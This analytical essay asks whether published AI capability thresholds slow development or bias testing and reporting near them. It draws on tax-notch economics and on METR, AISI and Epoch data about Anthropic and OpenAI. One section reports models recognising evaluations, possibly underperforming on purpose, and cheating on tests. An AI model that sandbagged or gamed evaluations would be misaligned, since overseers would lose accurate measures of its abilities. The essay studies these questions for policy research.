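In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of what it adds. Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of safety, the companies split it equally, and adding x units costs x². Without regulation, each adds 1 unit and the product reaches 2. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist's final product to reach at least 1.6. The general developer can add nothing, because the specialist will still have to reach 1.6, so the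 minimum lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.6. The general developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.2. The specialist's falls from 3 to 0.64, which is still better than leaving the market.

Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable minimums for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can then rely on the other's investment. Their regulator sets a minimum level of safety, not a capability threshold, and their two companies are partners rather than competitors. Still, the backfiring result suggests that threshold rules could reduce safety if they bind only one company in a chain. For example, if a law required application companies to add safeguards once a model became dangerous, the model's developer might invest less in safety.

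### Large steps and abilities that come together

Developers release successively better models, so the AI ability available to the public rises in steps. If each step is 5 units and the gap is 2 units wide, a model that crosses the threshold has a 40 percent chance of landing in the gap. If it lands beyond the gap, the developer has no reason to hold it back.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical abilities, which suggests that crossing a threshold sets a developer back roughly a month. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a new model might bring roughly two months of progress. If these figures are right, the chance of landing in the gap is one half. A developer could therefore have reason to hold back many models, if it could control where they ended up.

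It is doubtful that developers have that much control. A developer chooses the data, computing and methods for a training run, and learns afterwards what the model can do. Suppose the result varies around the target with a standard deviation of σ. Aiming one unit higher then increases the chance of crossing by at most 0.4/σ, so the expected cost of that unit is at most 0.4K/σ. If this is less than b, the developer always gains by aiming higher. With b = 10 and K = 20, aiming just below the threshold makes sense only if σ is under 0.8 units. If the gap of 2 units represents a month of progress, that is about 12 days of progress. The developer could test snapshots during training and keep the last one below the threshold, but the tests would have to be equally precise.

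In this model, a developer with less control might slow down a little over a wider range instead of stopping sharply just short of the threshold. If σ is 3, the expected cost of aiming a unit higher is at most 2.7, and it falls on either side of the threshold. If each further unit of ability costs 1 more than the last, the developer aims up to 2.7 units lower than it otherwise would. Vague wording has a similar effect, because a developer that doesn't know where a threshold lies can't stop just short of it.

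The value of b also depends on whether the developer can hold back the dangerous ability without holding back others. Few customers pay for detailed knowledge of pathogens. If that knowledge is worth only 0.5 a unit, the gap is 40 units wide, and a developer that can leave it out of training should do so and improve everything else. This would be real restraint, and is probably what a biology threshold is meant to encourage. But finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as fixing them, and a model that automates AI research has to be good at programming and planning. Holding those abilities back would mean giving up much of what customers buy, so b is large and the gap is narrow. A deliberate stop is therefore more likely near a biology threshold than near one for cybersecurity or AI research.

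### What taxpayers and firms do near cutoffs

Kleven and Waseem studied about a million Pakistani income tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. When someone's income passed a cutoff, a higher tax rate applied to all of it. At 300,000 rupees, the rate for self-employed people rose by 2.5 percentage points, so earning one more rupee added about 7,500 rupees to the tax bill. Kleven and Waseem found large pile-ups of returns just below the cutoffs, and larger ones where the tax jumped more. When a 2008 reform removed such jumps for wage earners, the pile-ups at those cutoffs disappeared.

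Many people did not respond, however. Just above each cutoff is a range of incomes where people could work less and still keep more money. About 90 percent of the wage earners in this range stayed there, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. This was probably partly because they did not know about the notch or pay attention to it, since experienced filers made the mistake less often. That explanation hardly applies to a large AI developer, which knows its own thresholds. But wage earners also had less freedom than the self-employed to adjust their incomes, and a developer that can't steer a model's ability precisely has a similar problem.

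The pile-ups were also large even though earnings responded weakly to ordinary tax rates. For the self-employed, keeping 10 percent more of each additional rupee would raise earnings by only 1 to 3 percent. So if AI models bunched below a threshold, that would not mean developers respond strongly to safety costs in general.

French companies are a closer comparison because they grow over time. At 50 employees, a company has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records covering nearly all French companies from 1995 to 2007. Far more companies had 49 employees than 50, and there were fewer large companies than the pattern among small ones predicted. From this shortfall,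 the paper estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether the same rules slow innovation. In their model, a company grows by entering new product lines through innovation. Once it reaches 50 employees, which with their numbers happens at about 14 product lines, the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 percent on all its profit. Adding the fourteenth line therefore brings a tax on all 14, which takes more than a third of the new line's profit. Their formula implies that innovation slows most just before the threshold. A company one product line below it innovates, per line, at about 40 percent of the rate of smaller companies, while a company above it innovates at about 95 percent of that rate.

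The data showed a similar dip. Among 182,347 companies, larger ones were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share dipped among those with just under 50 employees. As a stronger test, Aghion and colleagues looked at 20,640 manufacturers that exported. When foreign demand for a company's products grew, it usually patented more about two years later, but companies with 45 to 49 employees did not. The dip affected only minor inventions. A company near the cutoff that still chose to innovate tended to try for a major invention, since a small success would leave it only just over the cutoff.

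Of these cases, this one best supports the idea that an expected threshold can slow progress before anyone crosses it, and it also includes the leap over the gap. However, the French duties are permanent and grow with the company. The burdens AI developers have faced so far were partly temporary, and the companies kept growing quickly, so any similar slowdown in AI would probably be weaker.

### Real restraint and misreporting

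A pile-up below a cutoff can also come from misreporting. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared the headcounts companies declared on their tax returns with headcounts calculated from payroll records, using the same definition. The tax returns showed a spike at 49 employees, but the payroll records did not. Garicano and colleagues found a fainter drop at 50 in payroll records, but they counted employees differently.

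The share of companies that declared too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the cutoff. Companies just above it were especially likely to leave out exactly enough employees to declare 49, which is hard to explain as careless counting. Understating the headcount also seems to have helped companies avoid works councils. The share of companies that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, jumped from around 25 to 60 percent once the declared number passed 49.

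Firms risked little by misreporting their headcount on tax returns. Errors in payroll declarations can bring heavy fines, but the headcount on the tax return doesn't affect the tax, and inspectors rarely look at it. The headcount that legally matters is hard to calculate and not public, so unions and employees often rely on the one on the tax return.

Askenazy and colleagues advise caution about the studies that used declared headcounts, including the work on innovation. If many companies avoided the rules, the estimated cost of those rules may well be wrong. But misreporting alone does not easily explain the dip in patents, which are recorded in a separate register. Larger companies patent more, so any that pretended to have 49 employees should have raised the patent rate at that size. The dip could still be misleading if the companies that misreport patent unusually little.

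In Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem could separate real responses from misreporting among wage earners, because employers also reported their wages. About two-thirds of the response was real. Self-employed people, who had no employer to report their income, bunched more. In both countries, researchers could measure misreporting because they had a second record that was harder to manipulate. An AI developer runs most of the tests on its own models, and outside testers depend on it for access. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the most popular of 98 statements was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, with an average rating of 1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2.

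*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models how people who want to pass a cutoff, such as a minimum credit score, choose between improving and faking an improvement. Faking takes less effort but generally raises the score less, so it appeals most to people who are already close. An institution that expects this can set a stricter cutoff to make real improvement more worthwhile. An AI developer may instead want to stay below a cutoff, but it can make the same comparison between real change and manipulation.

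In the notch example, suppose the developer can also understate its model's ability, by reporting selectively or testing less thoroughly, at an expected cost of 4 per unit from the risk of being caught. For a model that could reach 103, holding back to 100 loses 30, crossing openly costs 20, and understating costs 12. Understating is the cheapest option for any model up to 5 units over the threshold. Reported results would bunch just below 100 while real ability went as high as 105, and the threshold would not have slowed development. If outside checks raised the expected cost above 10 per unit, the developer would hold back models less than 2 units over the threshold and cross openly with the rest.

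## Whether capability growth has slowed near thresholds

If an expected pause or burden slows growth in real capability, the restricted capability should grow more slowly as it nears its threshold. It should also grow more slowly than capabilities that trigger nothing, since a general cause such as a chip shortage would slow them all. Damping like that in Krugman's model would also make growth steadier, with fewer large jumps. If thresholds work more like notches, models should cluster just below them and then jump past them. In either case, the change has to start after people begin to expect the threshold and before any model triggers it.

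Anthropic's acceleration threshold is a special case because it limits the pace of progress rather than the level of ability. A company could stay under it and keep improving its models, as long as it didn't double its earlier pace. Damping would then show up as a pace that rises but levels off at, say, one and a half times the old one.

### Why slowing is hard to measure

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about the speed of AI progress need a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. No such scale exists for AI. A small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

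METR's "time horizon", for example, expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length again. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improved steadily would seem to progress quickly up to half an hour and then slow down. If a threshold lay at about an hour, this would look like damping even though nobody had held anything back.

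A sudden break in a trend is better evidence of a real slowdown than a gradual bend, because a smooth distortion of the scale can produce only the bend. Krugman's model predicts gradual damping, so any evidence for it would probably be of the weaker kind.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict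 reviewed that person's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates of this ratio from 1.1 to 2.9.

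METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR was less sure of that broader claim because it did not know how closely benchmark scores track real-world ability. Anthropic's models were also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further growth harder to detect.

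When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

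Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published AECI figures are therefore only part of the basis for METR's conclusion.

### Other explanations of the acceleration

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. In the earlier example of a doubled year, effective computing grows 81-fold. If computing still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three times the usual rate. Research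 also needs computing for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate takes about nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra's very uncertain estimate was about ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff had informally reported.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less of it to AI. In the formula Tadepalli uses, tripling software progress takes more than seven times the labour if computing for experiments stays fixed, but only three times if it grows in step with labour. Tadepalli infers that Anthropic bought more computing for experiments, because it would have had good reason to once its researchers could suddenly test more ideas. If so, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This inference from incentives is weaker evidence than a measurement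 of the computing used for experiments would be. METR's finding doesn't settle the question, because it concerns computing for training.

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread in which the blogger nostalgebraist later discussed METR's report, suggests that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced "reasoning" models, trained to work through problems at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up similarly about a year later. If the same training method caused both accelerations, AI assistance may have contributed little to Anthropic's.

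The shape of the curve is also disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that the data fitted well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump and no change of pace, but that the internal models ruled this out.

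These disagreements matter a lot for judging whether Anthropic met its threshold, which requires that automated research plausibly caused much of the doubling. They matter less for damping, because none of these accounts describes growth as slowing.

### Whether the acceleration rules out damping

Anthropic's capability growth sped up in the year it approached its AI research threshold, whereas damping would have slowed it. The acceleration began about four months before Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally, so that commitment did not prevent it. An estimate of 1.9 is just under the limit of two, which is consistent with bunching, but METR's interval extends well to either side.

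That imprecision could hide a modest effect. If worry about the threshold had cut Anthropic's pace by a fifth, the pace without that worry would have been about 2.4 times the old one, which is still inside METR's interval. Unlike Krugman's fundamental, AI research ability also feeds back on itself, because better models speed up work on their successors. Growth can therefore accelerate towards a threshold even while something is holding it back.

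Comparing Anthropic with other developers is only a limited test of damping. The company closest to a threshold on acceleration was accelerating more than the rest, but this is weak evidence against damping because a threshold defined by acceleration will always be closest for the company accelerating most.

Few people seem to have expected the threshold to arrive so soon. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace for the year. Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it had failed to recognise an earlier acceleration in time. If its managers didn't see the threshold coming, they had no reason to slow down for it.

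Anthropic also had little to fear from its threshold. After February 2026, it promised to delay development only in narrow circumstances, and it had already planned most of the other measures. Krugman's model predicts that such a weak promise would slow progress only a little. The Anthropic case is good evidence that publishing a threshold doesn't by itself slow a developer, but one company with a weakened commitment can't show how developers would respond if they firmly expected a long halt.

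How Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety would have been more informative than scores. A shift towards safety as its models neared the threshold would have been a sign of restraint, even in a year of rapid progress. METR had planned to check this division, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### The trend in general ability

Public data show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

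Its published scores also allow a rough check on METR's estimate. The score of Anthropic's best public model rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, about 13 points a year, and then to 162.5 by June 2026, about 22 points a year. The first score could be off by more than four points, and the later two by up to about three. If all three were off in the directions that most narrow the gap, the two rates would be about equal, at 16 to 17 points a year, but that combination is unlikely.

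| Measure | Pace since autumn 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| AECI, METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| AECI after allowing for a jump at Mythos (dprkay) | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's best public model | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI's public index, best public model of any developer | 1.2 |

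The last two rows compare only the scores at the start and end of each period, up to June 2026, so they are much cruder than METR's fit. But they suggest that the acceleration doesn't appear only in data that Anthropic controls. Growth continued after June. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, though some of the increase may come from updates to the index.

A general index can't show whether developers held back a particular ability. That requires comparing abilities with and without thresholds. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures, with the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programming is close to the thresholds for cybersecurity and AI research, while mathematics has no threshold of its own. If thresholds were slowing progress in programming, it should have fallen behind mathematics,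 but both sped up. Developers can train models on either kind of task by checking answers automatically, and this probably affected progress more than any threshold did.

The results in METR's capability update of November 20, by Kinniment and colleagues, suggest the same conclusion. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

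A more ordinary explanation for this weakness than damping is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which is difficult for choosing a research direction or judging an argument. Damping could also explain poor research judgement, because a model would need that ability to replace Anthropic's research staff. But a threshold would hold back only the ability it covers, and the weakness extends across judgement generally. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and no developer has a threshold for philosophy.

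### Cyber abilities

Some of the best measurements of cybersecurity capability come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies and has no threshold of its own to avoid reaching. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 percent of the time in early 2024.

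AISI also estimates a cyber time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes with a given reliability. An 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, for example, means that the model succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed even the faster trend. AISI was unsure whether they marked the start of a new trend.

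So growth was accelerating in the months before August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Some of that acceleration may come from the scale, however. Fithian's result implies that if cyber tasks resemble METR's software tasks, horizons between 2 and 30 minutes would lengthen quickly even with steady progress. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) in this analysis, which makes models easier to compare but may understate what the newest ones can do with more.

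Evidence from outside the tests also suggests a large increase in ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. The number of disclosures depends on how many people are looking for flaws as well as how good their tools are, but a developer can't easily lower it by testing a model less thoroughly.

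OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index show what looks like a plateau below a threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, and OpenAI's best model in July, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 161.1. Astra scored 166 on its release in September, and Epoch AI later put it at 169. This resembles the pause and jump that a notch would produce.

The plateau mostly disappears when we compare similar products. GPT-5.5 Pro was a premium version. The standard model improved by 2.4 points between April and July, from GPT-5.5's score of 158.7. That is about 11 points a year, which is somewhat below the general trend, but the difference is well within the error of the scores. The timing also doesn't fit damping, because OpenAI's managers would have had to anticipate in the spring a result that seems to have come as a surprise in August.

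### Biological abilities

The record in biology is harder to interpret. AISI reported that abilities were improving rapidly in all the areas it tested, which is evidence against a general slowdown. But that finding is too broad to show whether progress in biology slowed just before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was scoring more than twice as high as human experts on virology questions with images, but a single score can't show how fast the ability was growing near the threshold.

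A developer would also give up much less by holding back a model's abilities in biology than in cybersecurity, so the lack of a slowdown in cyber ability is only weak evidence about biology.

### Restricted releases and abilities held back

Developers have openly limited who can use some abilities. Anthropic let partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws, use Claude Mythos Preview before the public could. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. OpenAI also at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

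In each case, the developer had already built the model and restricted access to abilities it already had. OpenAI limited Astra because it had found that the model was Critical. The immediate reason for restricting Mythos Preview was an ability that Anthropic had observed, since it announced in April that the model could find software flaws by itself. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model specialised in the sensitive ability, to carefully chosen customers, which is almost the opposite of holding the ability back. If developers slowed down in anticipation of a threshold, the evidence would have to appear earlier, for example as a postponed training run or as material left out of the training data before anyone had measured the ability.

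Comparing a restricted ability with related abilities in the same model could reveal restraint in training. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separates the Epoch index into subjects. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. Differences in the two companies' training priorities are a likelier explanation for Astra's lower software engineering score than an effort by OpenAI to hold back skills related to hacking. Astra also reached the Critical cyber threshold, so if OpenAI tried to keep it below, the attempt failed.

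Leaving dangerous biology out of training data would reduce a model's real ability, while restricting its release would not. But a developer might filter the data because the knowledge is dangerous and hardly anyone would pay for it, rather than because of a threshold. To attribute the choice to a threshold, we would want to see the filtering begin or become stricter as models approached it, or relax after the developer moved it.

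Restricted releases can also make capability growth appear to slow when it has not. If a developer withholds its strongest models near a threshold, the public record levels off, then jumps when it releases one. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once METR included recent internal models. On two dates when METR's graph showed both a public and an internal model, dprkay found the internal one ahead by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. Those gaps are small, but they would grow if a developer kept training while delaying its releases for longer.

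## Whether testing and reporting weaken near thresholds

Capability growth did not visibly slow as models approached their thresholds in 2025 and 2026. Thresholds could still slow apparent progress by influencing which abilities developers test for, since they find only what they look for, or which results they publish.

### Why testers might look less hard

A developer testing a model has to decide when to stop. Suppose another week of elicitation costs 1 and is worth 4, because the developer learns more about its product and is less likely to get an unpleasant surprise after release. If the extra week shows that the model has crossed a threshold, safeguards and delay cost the developer another 20, as in the earlier example of a notch. The extra week is worthwhile to the developer only if the chance of such a finding is below 15 percent.

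The motive to stop testing is strongest when a model looks just short of the threshold and better tools or more attempts might carry it over. If the model is far below the threshold, the chance of that is close to zero, so the threshold gives no reason to stop. If it is far above, even a quick test will show the crossing, so stopping early would not avoid that finding. Measured ability could therefore cluster below the threshold even if no one makes a false statement.

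Testing can also become biased without anyone deciding to do less of it. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold, and measurement error is equally likely to put its score above or below. If a team accepts a low score but retests once after a high one, in case something went wrong, and uses the second score, it will end up with a low score 75 percent of the time. Repeating a surprising test is sensible, but repeating only the tests with high scores creates a bias.

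Developers rarely publish how much work went into a test, so outsiders can't measure how testing effort changes as models approach a threshold. The available evidence is less direct, covering how much weak testing can lower a score and what developers did in a few cases near a threshold.

### How much elicitation changes a score

In early 2025, Anthropic tested two of its models on part of a set of AI research tasks. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.21 and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks, which is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for that model and ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

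| Test | Weaker elicitation | Stronger elicitation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR ran the test instead of Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | The score allowed for several attempts instead of one |
| One set of Meta's cybersecurity tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation |

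Allowing several attempts is reasonable when a user can tell which one worked, as with a program that either runs or doesn't. If a model succeeds on 15 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. A developer could correctly report either figure for the same model.

Critics picked these cases because they were striking, so the cases show how wide the gap can be but not its usual size. All of them involve models from 2025 or earlier. No evidence shows that the developers tested weakly because a threshold was near, and haste or inexperience would be enough to explain the low scores. Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber abilities even with better elicitation, although Meta's own tests were too weak to establish that.

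Still, a developer that wanted a low score could get one without doing much out of the ordinary. If stronger elicitation raised scores as much as one new model does, and a new model came out every two months, weak testing could delay a declared threshold crossing by about two months.

### Models that recognise tests or underperform

A model can also lower its own score, but there is little evidence so far that models do this strategically. In *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR described using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and concluded that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR also found many cases of cheating, which would tend to raise a score.

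Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, Mowshowitz thought developers would probably catch deliberate underperformance over time, but was less confident they would catch a model that lacked the motivation to do its best, and thought this already happened to some extent. Either kind of underperformance would cause damping only if it increased near a threshold, for instance because a model knew where the threshold was and wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing it.

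### When models outgrow the tests

Even good elicitation can't make a test informative once it has become too easy. The Decoder reported that when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Solving one more or one fewer of those five changes the success rate on them by 20 percentage points, so METR gave no precise estimates for models in that range.

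Developers then have to rely on judgement instead of measurement, as Anthropic did in its February *Risk Report* (2026). One of Anthropic's internal suites of AI research tasks had a "rule-out threshold" of 0.6, and a score below it would have been evidence that the model could not match an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on that suite, and at or near the maximum on most tasks in another.

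Scoring above a rule-out line does not prove that a model has the ability, so Anthropic could reasonably turn to other evidence. But this use of the test is one-sided, because a score of 0.59 would have supported the verdict that the model had not crossed the threshold, while the actual score of 0.613 did not count against that verdict.

In 2025, developers often published test results without saying what result would have changed their conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI thought its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but it did not explain why these results fell short of its threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet reliably help people past the main bottlenecks in building a weapon. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests, with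 no human scores for comparison.

Those conclusions may have been right. But if a developer doesn't say in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, scores can rise from one model to the next while the verdict stays the same. Vague wording in the threshold has a similar effect, because people can disagree about whether help is "significant" even when they agree on every score.

### The survey behind Anthropic's February report

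Anthropic had nearly exhausted its automated tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Staff estimated that the model had made them 30 to 700 percent more productive, with a median of 100 percent.

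METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected to how Anthropic had designed and used the survey. The lowest answer staff could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 percent. The survey would have produced the same unanimous result whether everyone put the chance at 40 percent or at 1 percent.

Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could have nudged people towards answers that understated the model's capabilities.

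Five of the 16 first gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had in mind a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR considered this miscount a significant problem and expected Anthropic to correct it.

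Following up only on the worrying answers can bias a result even if no one is dishonest. METR called this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people, although METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The survey was also a poor substitute for elicitation. Staff had to guess what the model could do with tools nobody had built, and some of their experience was with earlier versions. After its own experiments with programmers, METR doubted that people could accurately judge how AI affected their work. It was especially sceptical of people's guesses about the best performance anyone could get from a model they had hardly used.

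METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based this judgment on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of public accounts of Opus 4.6 automating research in any key field. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It also pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

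Anthropic seems to have missed such a speed-up at the time. In its February report, it estimated with low confidence that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. METR later dated the acceleration to October 2025. Four months is a short time to detect a change of pace from a handful of models, so a lack of data explains this as easily as a wish to avoid the threshold.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, but it let METR publish its criticisms without redactions. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

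### A factor of 1.97

The closest known case came in August 2026, when Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models as of July 15. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration was a doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was under the threshold.

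METR also read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was more open about how close it was to the threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to show a change of pace early, implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

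If 1.97 was right, the public statement of "less than 2" was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for an acceleration of 1.2, which would have been much less concerning. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and that the public version understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. That is also compatible with 1.97, but someone who had seen only the two public statements might have guessed about 1.7.

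The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is roughly what METR's later interval for Anthropic's pace suggests. A measurement of 1.97 would then leave about a 46 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, the chance would be lower.

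Another reason to think Anthropic had not crossed the threshold is that the policy requires automated research to have plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it thought its models had become a key factor in keeping up the faster pace. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

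METR also agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, so their disagreement was about how Anthropic described its position in public. An early-warning threshold is set low enough that a company can cross it while its models are still fairly safe. But the warning is less useful if the public learns only which side of the threshold the company thinks it is on.

The choice of measure could also have affected the verdict. The August report covered Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored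 50.3 percent.

Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work without trying to give it broad general skills. If so, an index of general ability would understate how much Model 2 could speed up research. But the research test has problems too, since Mythos 5 scored lower on it than the older Mythos Preview, at 54.8 percent.

### Why the near miss does not show intent

A quantity that rises steadily towards a threshold has to pass through the values just below it. Suppose the acceleration factor rises by 0.1 a month and a developer reports every six months, so the factor rises by 0.6 between reports. The chance that a report falls no more than 0.03 below the threshold is then 5 percent. A near miss like that would look a little suspicious if it were the only comparison anyone had made. With ten independent comparisons, across several thresholds and reports, the chance of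 at least one near miss would be 40 percent.

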